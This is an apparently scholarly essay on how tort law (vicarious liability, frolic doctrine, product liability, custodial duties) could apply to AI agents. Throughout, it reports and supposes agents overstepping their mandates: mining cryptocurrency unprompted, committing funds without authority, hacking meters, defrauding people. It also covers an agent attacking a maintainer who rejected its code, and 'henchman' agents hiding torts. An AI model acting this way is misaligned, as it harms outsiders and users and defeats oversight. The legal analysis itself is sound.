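Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should fill gaps until the United States has proper AI regulation, and support that regulation afterward. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation. Lawsuits can take years and most settle, so courts are slow to produce clear rules. The companies most eager to release models may also be those that most underestimate the danger, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. They still want to keep tort law, partly because it can adapt to new technology and is harder for an industry to capture than a single agency.

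Weil would put liability at the center and use regulation to fill the gaps. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he argues that regulators need some agreement about the danger before they can write rules, whereas liability increases with the harm that actually occurs. Compensation does increase with actual harm, but courts awarding the punitive damages he proposes would face the same disagreement about the danger. He accepts that liability fails if near misses are rare, and that it cannot cover some indirect harms. For example, if one company's open release pushes a rival to rush out a dangerous model, the rival's victims cannot sue the first company.

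Much of this disagreement is about facts. Better evidence could show how much risk remains after careful testing, how often small failures precede large ones, and whether juries will call a release negligent when the developer followed standard practice. If the remaining risk were tiny, section 20 would not apply, and the punitive damages Weil proposes would be smaller.

The disagreement about values would remain. Suppose a careful developer's agent burns down a stranger's house, but the model does far more good than harm overall. Ramakrishnan can accept that the stranger sometimes bears the loss, because he mostly sets aside fairness between the two parties and asks which rule does the most good for society. An English judge took the opposite view in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. He thought the owner should pay for the damage if the engine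 was profitable, and that the engine should not be used if it could not earn enough to cover it.

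## An employer's liability for employees, applied to AI agents

The judge in *Powell v Fall* thought whoever profits from an engine should pay for the fires it starts. Similar reasoning helps explain why an employer pays when an employee injures somebody while doing their job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. American lawyers call this form of vicarious liability respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is an obvious rule to try on AI agents, which take instructions in plain language and increasingly do jobs that employees used to do.

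### What the victim has to prove

Suppose a hotel porter swings a luggage trolley around a corner without looking and breaks a guest's foot. To make the hotel pay, the guest must prove that the porter was its employee, that he committed a tort, and that the tort was connected with his job. The claim fails if the porter was careful and the guest ran into the trolley, because there was no tort. It also fails if the porter broke the guest's foot in a soccer game on his day off, because the injury had nothing to do with his job.

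Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which Ramakrishnan quotes, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

Vicarious liability makes the hotel liable in addition to the porter, but the guest will usually sue the hotel because it has more money.

### Why employers pay

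One reason is that the hotel controls its porters. It picks them, trains them and can fire them, and it will do all this more carefully if it has to pay for their mistakes. Harold Laski, a political theorist whom Lior quotes, wrote in 1916 that letting employers be careless about this would give up "the most valuable check in the conduct of social life".

Another reason is enterprise risk. A business that keeps the profits of an activity should also bear the cost of the accidents that typically come with it. Hotel porters push heavy trolleys around corners, and sooner or later a trolley will hit somebody. The last reason is ability to pay. Few porters could compensate a badly injured guest, while the hotel can buy insurance and spread the cost over its room prices.

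These reasons support different limits on liability. Say the hotel forbids porters to take trolleys down the stairs, and one does it anyway to save time and hits a guest. If liability depends on control, the hotel has a fairly good excuse, because it gave the right order. It has no excuse under enterprise risk, since porters in a hurry are a normal part of running a hotel. Ability to pay would also make the hotel liable, but that reason is too broad, because it would make the hotel pay for the soccer injury on the porter's day off too, and nobody thinks it should.

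### Employees and independent contractors

A business is generally not vicariously liable for harm caused by an independent contractor. The main difference between a contractor and an employee is who controls how the work is done. Under the Restatement, an employer controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of an employee's work. A hotel that calls a plumber specifies which leak to fix but not how. If the plumber carelessly floods the shop next door, the shopkeeper ordinarily has to sue the plumber rather than the hotel.

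Lior distinguishes employees from independent contractors using factors from an older Restatement, including how much control the hirer has over the details of the work, how much skill it takes, how long the relationship lasts, and what kind of relationship the parties believe they have. She thinks AI agents meet the vast majority of the criteria for employees, mainly because humans choose their tasks and direct their work.

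The hotel chooses which leak the plumber fixes, but that doesn't make the plumber its employee, because the plumber decides how to fix it. A goal-directed agent looks more like the plumber in this respect. The homeowner in the earlier example told the heating agent to cut the gas bill and left it to work out how. He may still have had the right to approve each step, which would count as control even if he never used it. The developer had more influence than the homeowner over the agent's methods, because it trained the agent. A court could therefore find that the agent was the developer's employee and the homeowner's contractor.

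A better reason not to treat AI agents as contractors is that the victim would have nobody to sue unless courts also held someone else liable. The shopkeeper, by contrast, can sue the plumber, who probably has insurance.

### Lior's case for the analogy

Lior argues that the comparisons with products, animals and slaves all share one structure, in which a human controls something that harms a victim but cannot pay damages itself. Because agency has the same structure, she would apply agency law directly. She would still let victims bring a product claim when they can prove a defect, but she expects a defect to be hard to prove when nobody can explain how the system reached its decision.

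She also points out that courts already know how to deal with drivers, delivery workers and other human agents, and that companies often buy AI to do these jobs. I think this is the strongest part of her case.

If a courier firm replaces a driver with a machine that drives just as badly, a pedestrian whose leg it breaks should still have a claim against the firm. Otherwise the firm could escape liability by automating, which would give it a reason to automate unrelated to cost or safety.

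Current American law conflicts with Lior's view. A 2006 comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and says they cannot be agents in the legal sense. Lior replies that the comment described programs only "at present", meaning in 2006, and that programs have changed a great deal since.

She admits that there is something false about calling software a servant. She wants the analogy to support strict liability for whoever controls the AI. That goes further than the rule for employers, who pay nothing when a careful employee has an accident. It also means that the analogies do not fully reduce to one another. A wolf's keeper, a dog's owner and a porter's employer may all have to answer for harm done by someone or something that cannot pay, but their victims have to prove different things.

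### Legal agents without personhood

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, would still require a wrongful act for liability, because he holds that tort law repairs only wrongful losses. If a machine's behavior emerges from its own learning and no human was careless, the law treats the injury much like one from a falling tree, and the victim gets nothing. Huberman would avoid this by treating autonomous machines as "pure legal agents without legal personhood". Their conduct could then count as tortious, although they would have no rights and could not be sued. Whoever deployed a machine would pay for tortious harm it caused in the course of deployment.

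The case of the poisoned friend shows how the two proposals differ. Under Lior's approach, whoever had most control over the heating agent is liable because the agent caused the harm. Under Huberman's, the friend must also show that turning off the fan was wrongful. The friend should be able to show this, since a human caretaker who turned off the ventilation with a gas boiler running would probably be negligent. But if the agent had left the fan on and the gas had leaked through a hidden crack in the boiler, the deployer would owe nothing under Huberman's approach.

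In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses agency law mostly to identify what can go wrong, such as an agent knowing things that its user does not. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kolt concludes the law's usual ways of managing human agents have no simple equivalents for AI, and turns to broad principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Those principles alone do not determine what a deployer would owe.

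Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software, but would use it as a list of requirements for engineers. For example, an agent told to buy a record player for under $450 might buy one for $350 when another shop sells it for $300, because the more expensive shop pays the agent's developer a commission. The agent has been helpful, but a human agent who did this would break the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to avoid such conflicts of interest and to disclose that they are AI. They do not propose employer-style liability, and suggest that harm to outsiders is perhaps better treated as a product liability matter.

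They also argue that existing safeguards limit what agents can do. An agent that tries to buy a $24 million book will run into its user's credit limit, and safety training makes most commercial models refuse to plan a bomb threat. This argument is persuasive for online shopping but less so for agents that can operate a whole computer. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that agents can get past technical barriers.

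### What negligence by an AI would mean

To apply a rule that depends on a wrong by the AI agent, courts need a way to recognize one. Ramakrishnan thinks this is easy enough for intentional torts. An AI agent that hires a hitman has pursued an end and chosen a means to it, which on this view is all the intention the law requires, whether or not the agent is conscious.

Negligence is harder to apply to a model, because it may produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could call careless. Some scholars would therefore compare the model's error rate with that of competent humans. Ramakrishnan calls the difficulty of choosing this comparison the "baseline problem".

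One trouble is that the humans may be using the same model. Suppose doctors working alone miss a certain disease in 5 percent of cases, and an update to a popular model causes it to miss 6 percent. If 90 percent of doctors simply follow the model, the profession's error rate is

0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 5% = 5.9%.

The model now looks almost average, although patients would be better off without it. If every doctor used it, it would match the profession's average exactly, however bad it became.

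General-purpose models also often have no obvious human counterpart. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and malfunctions, burning the house down. It is unclear whether a court should compare the assistant with a butler, an electrician, other AI systems in general, or only those of similar design and computing power. The choice could decide the heating case, because a heating engineer would know not to turn off the fan but an ordinary householder might not.

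Negligence law also judges people by their conduct in the particular case, not their average performance. A surgeon with the best record in the country is still liable if she carelessly injures a patient.

The baseline problem matters less for much misaligned behavior than for ordinary mistakes, because we can tell that an agent should not defraud people without knowing an error rate. The heating agent falls between the two, because it was trying to save money and did not intend to poison anyone.

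### Judging the model or the company

Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that vicarious liability makes courts examine the model's conduct when they should examine the developer's. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. If it copied the answer from a database its developer supplied, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. Ramakrishnan finds it absurd that the developer's liability might depend on that question.

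Vicarious liability could also distort safety decisions. A developer might limit a dangerous hacking capability by training the model to refuse suspicious requests, or by checking users' identities and giving approved users unrestricted access. Even if identity checks worked better, the rule would give the developer some reason to prefer the training, because a model that refuses suspicious requests is less likely to look negligent.

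The mushroom example is less damaging than it seems, because employers already face the same situation. A shop assistant who repeats a mistake from the company's manual may not be negligent, but the company can be negligent for writing it, and the victim can sue the company for its own fault. The example shows that vicarious liability cannot replace negligence, and Ramakrishnan accepts that the two could exist side by side. The distorted incentive would remain even then.

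### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Ramakrishnan admits that vicarious liability has one advantage over negligence law, which generally gives no claim for purely financial loss. For example, an agent might defraud a stranger to keep its user's business profitable, and the stranger would generally have no claim in negligence. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black hole".

To show how odd the result is, he imagines a famous stock trader whose talking parrot escapes and says intelligent-sounding things about the markets. Anyone who follows the parrot's advice and loses money cannot sue the trader for letting it escape. Existing doctrine gives the same protection to a developer whose model defrauds people, even though a model that lies to get money is very different from a parrot.

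The gap extends beyond fraud. A shop might use an AI agent to lock its doors when a customer seems to be stealing. If the developer carelessly failed to test the agent and it traps an innocent customer as a result, the customer probably has no negligence claim against the developer, because the law mostly covers deliberate confinement. The same problem arises when a chatbot causes a child severe distress but no physical injury.

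Vicarious liability would largely fill these gaps by treating the fraud or the detention as the agent's intentional tort and holding the developer liable for it. Ramakrishnan would instead create a new duty in negligence, requiring developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a person did them. Under this approach, courts could also hold other careless companies liable, such as a testing firm that missed the problem but could not plausibly be called the agent's employer.

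The two solutions give different results when everyone has been careful. If a well-tested agent defrauds a stranger of $10,000, the developer pays under vicarious liability, but the stranger bears the loss under Ramakrishnan's duty. An employer would normally have to pay if a carefully chosen bookkeeper cheated a customer for the firm's benefit, and it is hard to see why the customer should be worse off if the bookkeeper were software.

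### Which company is the employer

A worker usually has one employer, but an AI agent may have a developer, a deployer and a user who all direct it in some way. Lior considers two tests a court could use to choose between them: who sent the agent on the task, or who was best able to monitor and guide it. She prefers the second test, control, applied case by case. She expects it to point to developers while a technology is new and more often to owners and operators as its use spreads. If several of them shared control, each would be liable for the whole loss.

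The reasons for vicarious liability can support holding different companies liable, so they do not settle which one should be. Suppose a florist uses a large developer's agent to steer a delivery robot, and the robot carelessly hits a cyclist. The developer had more control over how the robot moved and has more money. But deliveries are the florist's business, so the enterprise risk is at least partly the florist's. Making both liable protects the cyclist, though neither company can tell in advance how much insurance it needs.

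Employer liability is harder to apply to developers that publish their models' weights. Ramakrishnan compares such a developer to a charity that gives a young person job training. If the trainee later commits a tort while working for somebody else, the charity is not the employer. A model running on a stranger's computer is likewise not working for its developer, so a developer that released it without safety training could be held liable only for negligence or under some new rule.

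### No money, no fear and no loyalty

Agency law controls human agents partly through penalties. An agent who exceeds her authority may lose her pay or her job, or be held liable in court. Desai and Riedl point out that software cannot consent to work for anyone and does not worry about penalties as a person does. A user cannot sue it for disloyalty, because it has no assets to pay damages.

This is a good objection to relying on agency law to keep an AI agent honest, but it is weaker against vicarious liability, which works by putting pressure on the employer. Lior argues that if the agent cannot pay or be deterred, the law has to influence the humans behind it. They can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off.

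Lior also thinks AI agents have no interests of their own, so the danger is excessive loyalty rather than disloyalty, with an agent taking extreme measures to finish its task. That describes the heating agent well, but not the Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency although no prompt had asked for it. If an agent can pursue something that serves none of its principals, Lior can no longer assume that everything it does is part of the job.

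### The Davos sponsorship

Press reports in March 2026 described an AI agent that had agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos, although its user had asked only for a speaking slot or meetings. Suppose that the organizer demands the money and, for simplicity, that American law applies.

The user looks most like the employer because the user assigned the task. The link to the job is also fairly clear. Paying for a sponsorship is one way to get onto a stage, so the agent was still trying to do what the user wanted. But agreeing to a price is not a tort, so vicarious liability would matter only if the agent had also done something wrongful, such as falsely telling the organizer that the user had approved the payment. The organizer could then claim what it lost by relying on the lie, perhaps a fee from another sponsor that it had turned away.

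If there was no lie, the dispute is about contract, and agency law has separate rules on when an agent can bind its principal. If a court applied them to software, it would first ask whether the agent had actual authority, which covers whatever an agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told to get an urgent document to another city by morning and pays $150 for a courier when the post would have cost $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so. But a reasonable assistant asked to arrange a speaking slot would not assume they were allowed to spend 24,000 francs.

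The user might still be bound by apparent authority, which depends on what the user led the organizer to believe. If the user had introduced the agent as the contact for sponsorship, or had paid for earlier deals it made, the organizer would have a good argument. If it succeeded, the user would owe the money, and the developer's terms of service might disclaim responsibility for the agent's mistakes.

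If there was no apparent authority either, the user owes nothing. A human agent who claims authority she lacks is ordinarily liable to the other side herself, but the organizer cannot collect from software. The organizer would also struggle to sue the developer for negligence, because its loss is purely financial.

A credit limit might have stopped the payment, but not the agent's promise. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain any irreversible step before taking it. That would have been more useful here, because the user could have refused before the organizer received an answer.

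## Frolic and detour, and what the rule encourages developers to do

An employer is liable only for wrongs a worker commits within the scope of employment. The vocabulary courts use to decide when a worker has strayed too far from the job comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), a case about a London traffic accident. A horse and cart knocked Joel down as he crossed Bishopsgate. Morison's driver had gone there to see a friend, although his job took him only between a London mews and Finchley.

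The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that Morison was liable if the driver was on his master's business and had gone out of his way, even against implied orders. Morison was not liable if the driver was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for Joel. Lawyers now call a small departure from the job a detour and a large one a frolic, and only a frolic ends the employer's vicarious liability.

### Motive, enterprise risk and close connection

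Most American courts look at the employee's motive, as does section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The test is fairly generous to victims, because intending to serve any purpose of the employer can be enough. A van driver who speeds to finish his deliveries and watch a football match is still partly working for his employer.

The test is much harsher on plaintiffs when the employee's motive is wholly personal. Geistfeld (2024), in *Reformulating Vicarious Liability in Terms of Basic Tort Doctrine*, describes a Utah case in which a patient with chronic pain said that a physician's assistant had touched her sexually and threatened to withhold her medication. Utah's highest court held in 2023 that the assistant's employer was not vicariously liable, because the assistant was not employed to do acts of that general kind. Geistfeld objects that the motive test ignores the power over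 the patient that the job gave the assistant. Critics have made similar complaints for over a century, but Geistfeld concludes that the test still "rules the land".

The best-known alternative comes from a case about a drunken sailor. Shortly after midnight on March 14, 1963, a Coast Guard seaman named Lane was returning from shore leave to his ship, which was under repair in a Brooklyn drydock. He had an unblemished record, according to the Eastern District of New York in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1967). For reasons that never became clear, he turned three large wheels on the drydock wall, opening valves that flooded the tanks on one side. The ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall.

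Lane was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, so the motive test would have left the drydock's owner with the loss. On appeal in 1968, Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable, reasoning that an enterprise should answer for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. Sailors on leave often get drunk, and this ship's crew had to cross the drydock to get back to their bunks. Friendly added that the government would have owed nothing if Lane had burned down the bar where he had been drinking, since a sailor in a bar poses no special danger.

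Friendly based this enterprise-risk test on fairness and doubted that it would prevent accidents. He thought a drydock owner who had to bear such losses might put locks on the valves, which was more likely to prevent them than anything the Coast Guard would do about its sailors. California's courts use a similar test, but most American courts have rejected it. Geistfeld thinks one reason is that it treats injuries as a cost of doing business, which implies that a business should pay for every injury it causes, even when nobody did anything wrong. He proposes a narrower version, in which an employer pays for an employee's purely personal wrong if the job foreseeably raised the risk of it above the level outside work.

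English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorized to do that the court can fairly treat it as part of the job. The leading recent case, *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020), concerned Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons who resented a disciplinary warning. The UK Supreme Court's judgment records that his managers asked him to send the whole workforce's payroll data to the company's outside auditors, and that he did so but kept a copy and later put it on a public website. It also records that more than 5,500 employees sued and that Skelton went to prison for eight years.

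The employees won in the two lower courts and lost unanimously in the Supreme Court. Skelton's job had given him the opportunity to leak the data, but that was not enough to make Morrisons liable. Nobody had authorized him to publish anything, and he was pursuing a personal vendetta instead of his employer's business. Four years earlier, the same court had held Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant who followed a customer to his car, told him never to come back and beat him up. In the later judgment, the court explained that the attendant was purporting to act on his employer's business. So the English test also gives motive a lot of weight, but motive isn't the only question.

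### When an AI agent is on a frolic

An AI agent that pursues its own aim, as the Alibaba agent did when it mined cryptocurrency, is the clearest case of a frolic. The heating agent that turned off a fan is at the other extreme, because it was trying to do what its owner had asked.

Many unwanted aims are harder to classify because they grow out of the assigned task. Suppose training rewarded the heating agent for low meter readings, and it breaks into the gas company's computers to set the reading to zero. This saves the owner money, so under the motive test it is part of the job, even though it is a crime. The owner then switches to electric heating and closes his gas account, but the agent keeps breaking in to hold the reading at zero. The later break-ins benefit nobody, so under the motive test they would probably count as a frolic, even though the agent is doing the same thing as before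 and, as far as anyone can tell, for the same reason.

Under the enterprise-risk test, the date the account closed would hardly matter, because agents that learn to pursue a measurement can be expected to pursue it too far, and this is a characteristic risk of using them. The outcome under the English test is harder to predict. The agent had authority to adjust the heating but not to enter the gas company's computers, so a court might put even the first break-in outside its "field of activities". But that break-in furthered the owner's business, while Skelton's leak did not further his employer's.

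An agent's motive is also hard to prove. Skelton's employer had a record of the warning he resented. An AI agent may write out its reasoning as it works, but the reasoning it writes may not be what determines its behavior.

The case for the enterprise-risk test is stronger for AI agents than for people. Sykes (1988), in *The Boundaries of Vicarious Liability*, asks in effect whether the wrong would have been less likely if the business had not existed. A porter who beats up a rival in love might have done so whatever his job was. An AI agent does nothing outside its deployment, so without the deployment it could not have done the harm. Geistfeld's comparison with the risk outside work gives much the same result, because an agent that exists only to work poses no such risk. His test would still excuse an employer when the misconduct was unforeseeable.

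### Yao's sorting rule

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to avoid guessing at motives by relying on the log of what the user and the agent did. A court would examine the particular step that did the harm and ask four questions:

1. Does the log contain an objective that a human set?
2. Does a chain of declared subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
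3. Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders?

If the chain exists but nobody authorized the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. The user is then usually liable only if he controlled or knowingly approved the harmful step. The agent that agreed to the Davos sponsorship is in this group. If there is no chain, or the agent has adopted a new final aim that it never presented to a human, Yao calls its conduct a "computational frolic". The answer to the fourth question determines whether the agent should have asked for permission, not which group the case belongs to.

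Yao argues that after a computational frolic, the user's liability ends completely and the developer becomes strictly liable for a design defect. The defect is that the system could abandon the user's plan without having to check back with the user. This result is attractive when the user is a homeowner who could not have foreseen the problem.

However, the frolic rule affects users' liability less than it seems to. Since Yao treats the other agents as contractors, most users would escape liability whether or not the agent was on a frolic. The rule mainly changes the claim against the developer. In Yao's own example of a frolic, a companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm, as in the Character.AI lawsuits. The injured person there is the user, so the rule has no user liability to remove.

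The second question can also be difficult. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an AI coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes and blog, and had not read the post before it appeared. Yao treats writing the attack as a shift toward a frolic because it was not grounded in the operator's instructions. But shaming a maintainer is one way to get code accepted, and a court that saw it that way would link the attack to the agent's objective.

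Yao recognizes that the company most likely to be sued often controls the log, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose log is missing or incomplete. That would not help when the log is complete but the agent has recorded a harmless subgoal as its reason for a harmful step.

### What the rule rewards

The point of making an employer pay is partly to give it a reason to prevent harm. A rule that stops at the edge of the job gives it no such reason beyond that edge, and this is a serious problem for AI agents if their worst behavior lies there. The argument has five premises:

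1. A company that cares only about money buys a safeguard when it saves more in liability than it costs.
2. Under vicarious liability, the principal (the person or company the agent works for) pays for harm within the agent's mandate and nothing for harm outside it.
3. Some of the worst things a misaligned agent does are outside its mandate.
4. A safeguard that prevents only those things therefore saves the principal nothing.
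5. The principal helps to write the mandate, and a narrower one puts more of the agent's conduct outside it.

If these premises are true, a principal has no reason to prevent the agent's worst departures from its job, and some reason to describe that job as narrowly as possible.

Suppose a company's agents cause 100 harms of $1 million each, 30 of them on frolics. The company can buy a $10 million safeguard that would prevent 20 of those 30. The table shows the total of what the company pays for the safeguard and what it owes victims, assuming the enterprise-risk test covers all 100 harms.

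| Test | Cost without the safeguard | Cost with the safeguard | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | $70 million | $80 million | Declines it |
| Enterprise risk | $100 million | $90 million | Buys it |

The safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $20 million of harm, so it is worth having. But under the motive test the company turns it down, because the 20 victims it would protect have no claim.

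The company might even prefer a more dangerous agent. If another model would cause 50 harms within its mandate and 60 on frolics, the total rises to 110, but under the motive test the company's bill falls from $70 million to $50 million.

The second premise assumes that everyone can tell in advance what a court will call a frolic. If the company thinks each of the 20 preventable harms has a 60 percent chance of counting as part of the job, the safeguard is worth $12 million to the company, and it will buy it. At 40 percent, the safeguard is worth only $8 million, and the company won't buy it. Vague law may protect victims better than clear law if companies expect to lose a large enough share of the cases.

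The fifth premise is weaker under the motive test than under some proposals for AI. An employer cannot escape liability just by forbidding an act, as Parke said in 1834. An instruction never to break the law would not help the owner of the heating agent if the agent broke the law to lower his bill. But *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 proposal, would make users responsible for what their agents do unless the model "wildly violates" its scope. The developer's user agreement and hidden instructions would help define that scope, along with the user's own prompts.

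That proposal gives the example of an agent that is told to book a flight and kidnaps an airline executive's son to get the tickets. The kidnapping is within the job under the motive test, because the agent acted to get the tickets for its user. It is surely outside the job under a test of wild violations, so the user would owe less for a kidnapping than for a botched booking. The developer might still be liable, but a rule that excuses the user more readily as the agent's conduct gets worse does little to make users careful.

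The limit on employers' liability is easier to defend for human workers because the workers are liable themselves. Morrisons did not have to pay for the leak, but Skelton was sentenced to eight years in prison, which can deter others from copying him. When an AI agent goes on a frolic, there is no employee to punish.

### Other claims that might close the gap

Victims could also sue under product liability, which Yao relies on, instead of only vicarious liability. In the example, this claim works if the company is a developer that sells the agent. Leaving out a $10 million safeguard that would have prevented $20 million of harm makes the design defective under the risk-utility test. If the 20 people it would have protected can prove this, the company expects to pay $90 million without the safeguard and $80 million with it, so it buys the safeguard.

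This fallback fails when a developer uses its own agent internally, since American product liability generally requires a sale or other distribution. Under Yao's scheme, the developer is then not liable as the agent's user, because the agent is on a frolic, and has no product liability either, because it did not sell or distribute the agent. Product liability also gives business customers no incentive to limit an agent's permissions, even when doing so would prevent harm.

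Direct negligence is a better reply because it applies with or without a sale. A victim would sue the company for its own carelessness, so it would not matter whether the agent had left its mandate. In the example, omitting the safeguard is negligent under the Hand formula, since its $10 million cost is less than the $20 million of expected harm it would prevent. The company would buy the safeguard if it expected more than 10 of the 30 frolic victims to win their suits without it. With the safeguard in place, the company would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing in negligence to any frolic victims still harmed.

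The Morrisons case shows how negligence can fall short. The trial judge found that the company bore no primary responsibility for the leak, so when vicarious liability failed, the employees could sue only the leaker, who was in prison. A developer that had followed standard practice might also avoid liability. Negligence also generally does not cover purely financial loss, and a victim may not be able to show which precaution would have stopped a particular agent. The incentive argument is therefore strongest for thefts and frauds, and for dangers that the industry does not yet know how to prevent.

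It is also an argument against limiting vicarious liability in this way, not against vicarious liability itself, because a company that pays for 70 harms has more reason to be careful than one that pays for none.

### What California's AB 316 changes

AB 316, the California law that stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, might settle the matter. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The definition of AI in California Civil Code section 1714.46 covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", which seems to include goals that nobody deliberately gave them.

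The statute prevents the developer of the heating agent from arguing that it owes nothing just because the agent acted on its own, but it leaves every other defense open. The developer could still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, or that the owner ignored a warning.

It is less clear whether a company could still argue that its agent was on a frolic. That argument closely resembles the defense the statute bars. But in a vicarious liability claim the victim normally has to prove that the wrong was within the scope of employment, so the company could say it was only pointing out a failure of proof, not raising a defense. A court might answer that the statute forbids a defendant to "assert" autonomy in any form. The wording supports either reading, and the question will matter only if California courts apply employer liability to AI agents.

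AB 316 removes a defense but creates no new claim. To hold the company in the example liable for any of the 30 frolics, the victims would still have to prove negligence, a product defect or some other ground of liability. Yao similarly reads the law as rejecting autonomy as a standalone defense while leaving open how the user and the developer should share responsibility.

### Making the agent follow the law

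In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggest influencing the agent's behavior more directly. They argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves and, at least in high-stakes uses such as government, require developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. The agents would have duties but no rights, so they would not need to become legal persons. O'Keefe and colleagues compare such an agent to a knife that could detect that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, which would be reasonable to require if knives could do it.

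They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal but obey the law only when the likely penalties outweigh the benefits of breaking it. Making principals pay gives a henchman some reason to behave, since a loyal agent does not want its principal to be sued, but only when somebody is likely to detect the wrong and trace it to the principal. They compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys the speed limit. A capable agent may find it easier to hide a tort than to avoid committing one, whereas an agent designed to follow the law would refuse to commit the tort even if it could hide it. In government the threat of damages is weaker still, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state.

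A duty on the agent would also cover what it does outside its job. Theft is illegal whether the agent steals for its user or for some aim of its own, so a court would not have to decide which.

The proposal depends on developers being able to train agents that reliably obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI already instruct their models not to act illegally, but say it is unclear how well the models comply. They treat designing law-abiding agents as a form of alignment. The proposal is therefore more convincing as a response to the loyal henchman, whose developer never tried to make it respect the law, than to a misaligned agent whose developer tried and failed.

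Developers may also have little reason to try, because some customers would prefer an agent that cuts legal corners for them. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore use liability and fines to discourage the sale and use of henchmen, and in some high-stakes settings would require proof that an agent follows the law before anyone deploys it. They present the idea as a complement to employer-style liability. Victims would still need that liability or something like it, because the agent cannot pay them.

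## The duty to control a dangerous person in one's charge

An employer may have to pay for its own carelessness even when an employee acts outside the scope of the job. Suppose a landlord knows that its night porter has attacked two people and gives him the master key anyway. If he attacks a tenant out of personal spite, the landlord is probably not vicariously liable, but the tenant can sue it for carelessly giving a violent man the means to reach her. A similar claim might succeed against a developer whose agent does harm unrelated to its assigned task.

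### The general rule and its exceptions

In general, nobody has a legal duty to stop one adult from harming another. Someone who overhears a stranger in a bar planning to burn down a shop can finish his drink and go home. Section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes an exception for people who have a special relationship with either the wrongdoer or the victim. The next four sections cover relationships with the wrongdoer:

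- Under section 316, parents must take reasonable care to control their young children.
- Under section 317, employers must do the same for employees who are outside the scope of employment, if the employee is on the employer's premises or using its equipment.
- Under section 318, people who let others use their land or belongings must control how they use them, if they are present and able to do so.
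- Under section 319, anyone who takes charge of a person must take reasonable care to control them, if they know or should know that the person is otherwise likely to injure somebody.

Section 41 of the Restatement (Third) similarly lists parents of dependent children, custodians, employers when the job makes it easier for an employee to do harm, and mental-health professionals.

A custodian is liable only for failing to take reasonable care, unlike a wolf's keeper, who is liable however careful they were. The victim doesn't have to prove that the person in the custodian's charge committed a tort. In a 1955 English case, a four-year-old ran out of a school into the road, and a driver crashed trying to avoid him. The council that ran the school was liable for failing to keep the gate shut, although nobody would call the child negligent. The same rule would help victims of AI, because a court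 could examine the developer's care without deciding whether software can be careless.

### The boys on Brownsea Island

The best-known English case on custody is the House of Lords' *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In September 1962 three officers took a group of boys from a Borstal, an institution for young offenders, to an island in Poole Harbour. The judges had to assume the yacht company's allegations were true. According to those allegations, the officers went to bed despite orders to keep the boys under control. Seven boys took a yacht, ran it into the company's yacht, then boarded that one and damaged it further. All seven had criminal records, and five had escaped from Borstals before.

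The Home Office, the government department responsible for Borstals, argued that nobody is liable for the wrongs of another adult who is not working for him. Lord Reid replied that the yacht's owner was suing over the officers' carelessness. The officers knew, or ought to have known, that the boys would probably try to escape by boat and damage something. The Home Office was not vicariously liable for the boys, but it accepted that it would be vicariously liable for its officers. The judges held, by four votes to one, that the officers could owe the yacht's owner a duty of care.

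The boys had acted deliberately, which made causation harder to establish. Lord Reid thought that when a human decision comes between the carelessness and the damage, that decision must have been "very likely to happen", not just a foreseeable possibility. He gave the example of buying a lottery ticket, where winning is foreseeable but not probable.

The victim of an AI agent that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs could struggle to meet this test. She might answer that a developer planning a million runs should expect about 100 failures. She might also argue that this stricter test does not apply, because Lord Reid reserved it for human actions. If a court treated the agent's choice like the failure of a machine, she would only have to show that the harm was of a foreseeable kind.

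Lord Diplock limited the duty to people with property near the place of detention that the boys were likely to steal or damage while getting away. If one of them had reached London and burgled a house a month later, the householder would have had no claim.

Lord Reid also distinguished the officers' disobedience from decisions about how to run a Borstal. Borstals deliberately gave boys some freedom to help them reform. One open institution with about 290 inmates had 172 escapes in a year. He thought its managers could be liable for keeping a repeat escaper there only if the decision was so unreasonable that they had not really used the discretion Parliament gave them. Parliament has given AI companies no such discretion, so a court could judge a company's decision to give an agent more freedom by the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

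### Tarasoff and the duty to predict

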